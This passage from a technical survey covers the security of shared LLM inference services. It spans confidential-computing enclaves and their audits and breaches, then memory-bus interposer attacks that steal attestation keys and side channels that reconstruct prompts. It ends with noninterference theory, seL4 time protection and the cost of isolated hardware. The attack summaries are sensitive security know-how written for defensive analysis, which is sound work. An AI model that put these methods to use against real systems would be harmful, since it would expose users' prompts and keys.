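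$$181 \times 12 \text{ microseconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ ms}$$

This accounts for more than half of the measured increase from 2.6 to 6.4 ms per step. A whole step recorded in advance and submitted as a single command took 2.59 ms in confidential mode and 2.50 ms without it.

The same change, together with fixes to SGLang, cut the throughput loss on a single GPU from 35–39% to under 1%. A large mixture-of-experts model lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, because encrypted traffic between GPUs grows with the number of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure services that split prefill and decode across machines, where they expect encryption to be harder.

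### Private Cloud Compute and other deployed systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs the server-side models for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system for ordinary server hardware, calls Apple's design the current state of the art. Apple uses a security model similar to the iPhone operating system's and runs inference in an environment that supports attestation. Apple also aims to keep no user data after a request and to let outsiders inspect the software.

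Both aims matter because an enclave achieves neither by itself. The software inside can keep a prompt in a log or an unerased cache block, where a later bug might expose it. A server that keeps nothing has no residual data to leak, but it also has no KV cache to reuse for the user's next request. Inspection matters because a measurement only identifies a program, and somebody still has to read the code to find out whether it sends copies of the prompts elsewhere.

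Other companies' systems differ a good deal in what outsiders can check. *OpenPcc* describes Google's Private AI Compute as hard to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program. According to the same source, Anthropic has published only a high-level overview of its approach. Meta's Private Processing uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere has added confidential computing to a product that gives each customer a separate deployment, and that the company plans to publish the serving software.

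OpenAI began testing its Private Inference feature with a small group of business customers in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Smaller companies such as NEAR AI and Phala already sell access to open models running in enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) estimates that enclave-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens.

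### Valid reports from unsafe systems

The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that an attacker could have exploited without invalidating the attestation:

- The system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used them to load malicious code.
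- The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have added fake devices with access to protected memory.
- The report contained no timestamp or random value from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

Meta now restricts the configuration files, verifies the hardware tables at startup and ties each report to a random value from the user's connection. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four, and the other eight were minor.

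A fresh attestation report can come from a different machine than the one receiving the user's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that the user verifies a genuine server but encrypts the data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's system was among those affected.

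Software outside the enclave can also undermine it. In a 2026 incident at Phala, an attacker used a flaw in the management interface to replace the startup scripts of other customers' confidential virtual machines. The new scripts copied the machines' secrets to the attacker's server. Phala says the attestation system was unaffected.

A second problem at Phala emerged in November 2026, when security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company dropped three providers after investigating the results. Miller reports that Phala was apparently one of them and that its breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection.

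Resellers can introduce another weakness. Venice offers end-to-end encryption between users and models in enclaves. However, the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it. According to Miller, an insider at Venice could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers. This had gone unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller.

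### Attacks through the memory socket

An attacker with physical access can insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. The attacker can then see or alter the encrypted data travelling between the module and the processor.

Observation alone can reveal secrets because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If $K$ is the key, $a$ the address and $m$ the data, the memory holds

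$$C = E_K(a, m)$$

with no random value that changes from one write to the next. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can recognise a value that returns. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, Intel adopted this method to protect up to 1 TB of memory. Its earlier, stronger method for personal computers covered only 512 MB.

WireTap and TEE.fail use these repetitions to steal signing keys. In a common signature method, the processor takes a secret one-time number $k$ a few bits at a time and uses each group to pick an entry from a table. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number requires 64 lookups. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry when the program fills the table, then recognises which entry each lookup returns. Once $k$ is known, the permanent private key $d$ follows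 from the signature $(r, s)$ and the hash $h$ of the signed message:

$$d = \frac{s\,k - h}{r} \pmod n$$

where $n$ is a public constant. For TEE.fail, a single signature was enough to extract an Intel attestation key.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Reading and changing memory in SGX, Intel's older type of enclave |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX |
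| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Control of a TDX virtual machine and its measurement |

KU Leuven gives the price of the Battering RAM device, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the price of WireTap, which took less than 45 minutes. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Battering RAM goes beyond observation by redirecting memory addresses. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop instead discards selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Both DDRop and TEE.fail also require the attacker to control the server's software.

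TEE.fail undermined GPU attestation. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for an unprotected virtual machine. They then presented an NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. A customer would have seen two valid reports while the workload ran outside any enclave. The researchers did not need to steal NVIDIA's signing key, because nothing trustworthy tied the GPU's report to the machine running the workload. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, Phala's open-source toolkit, which NEAR AI also uses.

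Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Intel does offer a stronger integrity mode on some newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM (Intel, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

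The vendors' position is reasonable for remote attackers, since a customer who only sends prompts has no physical access to the server. It is much less reassuring about the operator, who does have that access and whom many customers want to exclude. An attacker can also extract an attestation key from a server they own and use it to impersonate an enclave elsewhere, so physical security at a cloud provider's data centre does not protect customers who accept an attestation report from any genuine processor.

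The practical remedy is to accept reports only from processors in known, physically secure locations. Meta added controls on which processors its system trusts, and some blockchain projects are introducing location checks. Customers then have to trust whoever guards those locations as well as the chip maker.

### The NEAR AI intrusion

The intrusion at NEAR AI in November 2026 required no physical access. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights that can execute code contained in incoming data. Operators are supposed to protect it with an administrator password, but NEAR AI had not set one. The proxy, which receives outside requests, should still have blocked outsiders from reaching the function. Miller reports that between November 6 and 8 an attacker used a second flaw to get past the proxy, then ran malicious code inside the enclave.

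NEAR AI says the intruder could have observed requests on that server on November 8, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users and data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents that ran outside the enclaves. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the affected credentials. It found no sign that the intruder had accessed stored conversations or files from its Private Chat service.

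Customers could not have learned of the problem through attestation, because the server had started with exactly the software NEAR AI had published, and that software contained the vulnerability. The intruder introduced code later, through a function of the approved program.

Publishing the software gave outsiders a chance to find the problem. The app maker teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July. In August it noted the missing password, and in September it noted that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching the control functions. But it missed both the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code. Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack.

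### Tenants inside the same enclave

NEAR AI's enclave was built to keep out the operator and the host machine. It enclosed the whole inference engine as a single program, so the hardware did not isolate the tenants inside from one another.

| Threat | Does an enclave around the engine help? |
|---|---|
| The operator reads the server's memory through the host's software | Yes |
| The operator installs an engine that records prompts | Yes, if customers check the measurement |
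| Someone attaches an interposer to the memory | Only partly |
| An engine bug gives one tenant another's KV cache blocks | No |
| A customer times hits in a shared prefix cache | No |
| An intruder runs code inside the engine | No |

The leak at Cloudflare would have happened in an enclave too. SGLang read pages that belonged to its own process, so the processor and GPU would have decrypted them as usual. The customer would have received other people's data even if the connection was correctly encrypted.

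An operator can separate tenants by giving each one an enclave with its own engine, but must then pay to run a separate copy of the model for every tenant. A shared enclave needs the same salts, ownership checks and memory clearing as an ordinary server. Attestation can then let customers confirm that the operator is running a version of the software with those protections.

### Side channels that remain

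Encrypted memory does not hide which addresses a program uses. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack in which the host recovers prompts from an Intel TDX virtual machine while its memory stays encrypted. The host does this by watching the memory accesses of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The attacker first sends known prompts to find where the tokeniser's table lies in memory. The attacker then temporarily blocks memory pages and times the cache to trace each lookup to a 64-byte line and reconstruct other users' prompts. The reconstructed text was more than 90% similar to the original across several families of models.

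The detokeniser attack on shared processors exploited the same kind of lookup but recovered much less. A host has more control than a neighbouring program because it manages the virtual machine's memory pages. *OTRO* studies oblivious memory as a defence, which rearranges and disguises memory accesses so that their pattern no longer depends on the text.

The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that a neighbouring tenant may be able to observe the regular memory accesses of token-by-token generation even when the model runs in an enclave. It found no systematic study of how attention, KV cache accesses or speculative decoding leak information from enclaves. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts precise timers and turns off profiling tools on the GPU, which removes some ways of measuring these patterns.

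A hardware enclave does not stop a customer from timing replies from outside. The operator can still record the size and timing of every encrypted packet that enters or leaves the enclave, and so can run the same traffic analysis as a network eavesdropper. Padding hides token lengths from the operator only if the software adds it inside the enclave, before encrypting the answer.

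## What a guarantee of isolation would require

Salts, padding and enclaves each close particular leaks. A guarantee of isolation would also have to rule out undiscovered leaks. Computer scientists began working on that problem long before users shared GPUs.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into storage that another program can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. A program could, for example, send a signal by making the machine busier or quieter. Shared inference has leaks of all three kinds: unerased KV cache blocks, the number of cached tokens on a bill, and the time to first token.

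Weakening a covert channel does not close it. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can reliably send a message through any nonzero effect on the system, however small. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded two years later that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

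### Defining isolation by what a tenant can observe

Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) introduced noninterference, which defines security by what an observer can see and so does not need a list of channels. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards.

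For inference, suppose tenant A has a secret, and let $V$ stand for everything tenant B can observe: answers, the arrival time of each token, error messages, usage counts and bills. With everything else unchanged, noninterference requires

$$P(V \in E \mid \text{A's secret is } x) = P(V \in E \mid \text{A's secret is } y)$$

for any two secrets $x$ and $y$ and any set $E$ of possible observations. The definition compares probabilities because network delays and GPU speeds vary by chance. A relaxed form allows a small difference:

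$$\left| P(V \in E \mid x) - P(V \in E \mid y) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest advantage any attacker can achieve, however good their analysis. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a test gives a positive result for 5% of the texts A did not send, it can give one for at most 6% of the texts A did send.

How hard this definition is to meet depends on what counts as a secret. Sun and Xiao compare texts of equal length, so they don't treat length as secret. If length is secret too, B must get the same service whether A sends nothing or 100,000 tokens, so the operator has to reserve A's share of the machine even when A is not using it.

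Even for texts of equal length, separate caches satisfy the definition only if the time each step takes does not depend on the words. Sun and Xiao assume this for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Their theorems exclude mixture-of-experts models, where the choice of experts depends on the text. On a model such as DeepSeek-V3, the words in A's prompt could therefore affect when B's tokens arrive, even without a shared cache. The theorems do not rule out this effect, but it is not a demonstrated attack.

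### Bits per second and a single secret

Researchers often describe a leak by its capacity, the number of bits per second that a sender could reliably get through it. Even a leak of one bit per second can carry a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes, and a single bit can reveal whether A sent a particular text.

An average number of bits can be even more misleading. Suppose one user in 1,000 has sent a certain text. The answer for a randomly chosen user contains on average only

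$$-0.001 \log_2 0.001 - 0.999 \log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

because it is almost always "no". A channel that reveals the answer with certainty for every user therefore leaks about 0.011 bits per user, although the attacker's advantage is 1.

A limit on $\varepsilon$ says more about a single secret. Suppose a prompt contains one of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses, and the diagnosis falls within a single segment made up of whole cache blocks. If the service reads text only to look it up in the cache, Sun and Xiao's result limits an attacker's chance of guessing the diagnosis to

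$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 2.1%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess.

Repeated observations weaken this protection. If A sends the same text every day and the attacker makes a new observation each time, the limit after $n$ days is $n\varepsilon$. At 0.001 per day, the guarantee could be worthless after 1,000 days, so a provider that promises an $\varepsilon$ also has to state the period it covers.

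### Time protection in an operating system

There are four general ways to stop tenants from affecting each other through a shared resource: divide it between them, clear it when it changes hands, fix the timing of results in advance, or give each tenant separate hardware. Time protection combines the first three. Its best-developed version is in seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware). seL4's developers had already proved that programs cannot leak data through the stored state the kernel manages, but that proof did not cover timing.

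Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, gave each tenant a separate copy of most of the kernel. When the processor switches from Alice's program to Bob's, it goes through these steps:

1. The kernel blocks signals from Alice's devices, which could otherwise interrupt Bob's program and reveal what Alice is doing.
2. It switches to Bob's copy of the kernel.
3. It clears the small caches and other records of recent activity inside the processor core.
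4. It waits until a fixed time has passed, because clearing takes longer if Alice's program has changed a lot of data.
5. It starts Bob's program.

Clearing the larger caches would take too long, and it would not help when tenants run on different cores at the same time. The kernel divides these caches instead. The address of a memory page determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". For a cache of size $S$ with $w$ lines in each set and pages of size $P$, the number of colours is

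$$\frac{S}{wP} = \frac{256 \text{ KB}}{8 \times 4 \text{ KB}} = 8$$

for the second-level (L2) cache of the Intel processor in the tests. At most eight tenants can each have a colour of their own, and each then gets only an eighth of the cache.

Ge and colleagues measured leaks by having one program signal to another on purpose, since an unsuspecting victim would leak less. On the Intel processor, time protection reduced the leak through the L1 data cache from 4 bits per observation to 0.0006, which is within measurement noise. The L2 cache still leaked 0.05 bits. They attributed the remaining leak mainly to the prefetcher, which loads data that the processor expects to need.

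A leak through the kernel's own code fell from 395 bits per second to 0.0006 bits per observation, which Ge and colleagues called closed or negligible. But the program made 500 observations per second. If the estimate is accurate, that gives

$$500 \times 0.0006 = 0.3 \text{ bits per second}$$

and two cooperating programs could in theory transfer a 128-bit key in about seven minutes.

The protection itself adds little overhead. It increased the time for a switch from less than one microsecond to 30, compared with 271 for clearing every cache. The kernel then waited until 58.8 microseconds had passed, about 0.6% of a 10-millisecond turn. On the Intel processor, two test programs ran 0.1% to 5.5% slower, depending on the program and its share of the cache.

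Ordinary processors offer no way to clear all the state that affects timing, so researchers have added one to open processor designs. Wistoff and Schneider (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added an instruction called fence.t to a simple core, reducing its performance by about 2%. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, adapted it to a faster core that constantly moves values between registers. Clearing the table that tracks these moves would lose the program's data, so their version saves the values to memory first. It closed the three leaks they measured and slowed test programs by 1.0% on average.

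### What the proof covers

Measurements cannot show that no leak exists. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) proves that a kernel prevents timing leaks if it meets certain conditions and the hardware keeps to a contract. The hardware must let the kernel divide or reset every piece of shared state that affects timing, and the time a reset takes must reveal nothing. The proof holds whatever order a program reads memory in, as long as the program, and the kernel working on its behalf, stay within the tenant's own part of memory.

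This work also exposed a weakness in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had tried to put a small amount of shared kernel data into a known cache state by reading all of it at each switch. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless one knows the cache's rule for removing data, which processor makers generally do not publish.

The theorem does not yet apply to the real kernel. In September 2026, Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the proofs for seL4's abstract model and its C code were still in progress. The team had changed its approach after the first one broke existing proofs in more than 685 places. The planned result covers tenants who never communicate, on a single core without simultaneous multithreading. It does not cover memory controllers or the links between cores.

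Communication makes isolation harder, because even reading shared memory changes the cache and can reveal the reader's activity to the writer. Copying the data between separate areas of memory prevents this but adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page, according to Sison. An inference service would have to do this often, because its gateway, scheduler and GPUs constantly pass data to each other.

### Why batching changes the cost

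Time protection costs little on an ordinary processor because the programs would take turns anyway. During decode, tenants share each step. For the 13-billion-parameter model described earlier, a GPU that reads 1.5 TB per second needs at least

$$\frac{26 \text{ GB}}{1{,}500 \text{ GB per second}} \approx 17 \text{ ms}$$

to read the weights once. Thirty tenants in one batch can each get a token in that time. If they take turns, a full round needs about 520 ms, even if clearing the GPU between tenants takes no time at all.

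Fixing the timing in advance preserves the batch but can cancel the benefit of a shared cache. An older method, predictive mitigation, releases results on a schedule and slows the schedule whenever a result is late. It limits the number of bits that leak over a whole run, but gives little assurance about any single text. Sun and Xiao applied the method to recordings from an idle server, using a predictor designed with knowledge of how the attack worked. The most cautious setting kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but replies to cache hits arrived 10 to 12 ms later than they would have with separate caches.

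### Joining proofs across the layers

To prove isolation for a whole service, researchers would have to connect proofs about the hardware, the operating system, the engine and the model. Suppose layer $i$ adds at most $\varepsilon_i$ to what B can learn, whatever the other layers reveal. The total is then at most

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

so seven layers at 0.01 each would give 0.07. This works only if all the proofs cover the same observations and each layer provides what the others assume.

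Proofs about separate parts of one layer can already be combined. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did this for its Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines, by verifying each module and then combining the results. InfoQ (2026) reports that the servers using it are the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation of this kind. AWS (2026) says the proof is 330,000 lines long and claims memory safety, correct behaviour, confidentiality and integrity, but does not list freedom from timing leaks. The confidentiality theorem resembles noninterference and refers to a defined observer, according to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026). The theorem therefore cannot cover anything that a real tenant sees but the observer in the model does not.

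Moving from a specification to a program is harder, because a program can meet its specification and still leak. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random-number function whose specification allows it to return any whole number. A version that always returns someone's secret number meets that specification.

A proof can also fail in practice because the layer below does not behave as assumed. Sun and Xiao's lockstep construction requires the engine to release results at exactly the planned times. In one of their tests of timed GPU steps, the timer ran over by an amount that varied by about 10 microseconds on average, depending on how long the GPU had been idle. This variation gave an attacker an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57 at three of the four safety margins they tried.

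*SentryWard* (2026) checks that a GPU kernel's parallel threads do not make conflicting memory accesses and that its results match a reference version. It verified 105 kernels and flagged 64 for possible errors. Its proofs assume a particular model of how GPU memory behaves.

| Layer | What researchers have shown | Assumptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Processor core | Clearing closed the leaks that Wistoff and colleagues measured | Open processor designs; nothing outside the core |
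| Operating system | No leaks through stored data in seL4; a conditional proof for timing | One core, no communication, suitable hardware; timing proof for seL4 unfinished |
| Virtual machines | Confidentiality for the Nitro Isolation Engine | A defined observer; no claim about timing |
| GPU chip and driver | Attacks, including signals between hardware partitions, but no proof of isolation | Closed designs |
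| GPU kernels | Correct results for the kernels that *SentryWard* verified | An assumed memory model |
| Model architecture | Noninterference for 361 model files, by Küchler and colleagues | Fixed input sizes; correct server software; no timing or rounding |
| Engine's memory management | Ownership checks that block mixing of users' data, by Shi and colleagues | No protection from side channels |
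| Scheduler and prefix cache | Zero leakage for the lockstep construction | One server, a dense model, exact release times, answers independent of the batch |
| Network | Fixed packet sizes and intervals can hide token lengths and timing | The length of the answer stays visible |

Together, these results do not guarantee isolation in a working service. The biggest gap is at the GPU, because nobody outside the manufacturer has a complete description of the state that a proof would have to cover. NVIDIA published the source code of its kernel driver in 2022, but not the source code of the driver component that applications call. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) had to reconstruct the commands that this component sends to the GPU.

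Researchers also had to find out by experiment that NVIDIA's hardware partitions share an address-translation buffer. *PAGE404* (2026) describes another way to break GPU isolation, through the hardware's support for moving memory pages. A proof that left out either mechanism could be valid and still not hold for the actual chip.

A conditional proof could start from a contract that states which parts of the GPU can be divided or cleared by software, and how long clearing takes, so NVIDIA would not necessarily have to publish its whole design. Someone with access to the design would then have to check that the chip meets the contract. Work of this kind has begun on open hardware. According to *Time Protection*, a project page by seL4's research group, Trustworthy Systems, the Munich company PlanV will formally verify the implementation of fence.t. The group considers complete time protection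 impossible on present hardware.

### Separate hardware or a known amount of leakage

These gaps are the main argument for giving each tenant separate hardware. If nobody can list every channel through which a GPU can leak data, a tenant whose data must not leak should not share a GPU with other tenants. Separate machines also limit the damage from ordinary bugs. At Cloudflare, SGLang could not have read other customers' KV cache blocks with a separate engine and memory for each customer. Tenants who accept no leakage also lose no caching benefit by separating, since by Sun and Xiao's theorem they cannot benefit from each other's cached text.

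"Separate hardware" can mean several things. Tenants with their own GPUs may still share a server and the links inside it, and tenants with their own servers may still share a gateway, a monitoring system or the software that manages the cluster.

The cost depends on how busy the tenant is. Suppose a shared service runs batches of 30, while a tenant alone would average $b$ requests at a time. As long as reading the weights takes up most of each decode step, the tenant's cost per token rises by a factor of about

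$$\frac{30}{b}$$

A tenant with one request at a time pays 30 times as much, and one with 15 pays twice as much.

The opposite view also starts from a point Lampson made, that a customer who accepts some leakage can choose the cheaper option of limiting a covert channel's capacity. Ge and colleagues argue that cloud companies cannot ban processor sharing because they depend on keeping their machines busy. Small customers of a large model also need to share, because they could not afford a machine each. For many of their requests, a 1% advantage in guessing whether someone sent a known text would do little harm.

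Sun and Xiao's advice to use separate caches falls between the two positions because it keeps the savings from batching. They see any sharing of cached text between tenants who need isolation as a choice to leak, and think a provider should offer it openly and state the drawback.

| Arrangement | Cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Own servers | Up to 30 times as much per token in the example above | Network traffic; shared gateways and management software; the operator |
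| Own GPU in a shared server | Much the same | Also the links between GPUs and the host's software |
| Taking turns on one GPU | About 30 times as long between tokens with thirty active tenants | GPU state that software cannot clear; shared drivers |
| Shared engine, separate caches | 5.5% to 20% less throughput in the Isonomy tests | Other tenants' load; timing effects of expert routing; engine bugs |
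| Shared cache with Isonomy's delays | 1.6% to 2.3% less throughput in the same tests | Also any time saved by cache hits that an attacker can measure |

The argument for limited leakage is only as strong as the evidence for the limit. For Isonomy, that evidence covers only the services, routes and times that the researchers tested. A limit on timing leaks also does not rule out faults. A service could keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 for every cached text and still send a customer someone else's prompt because of one missing check.
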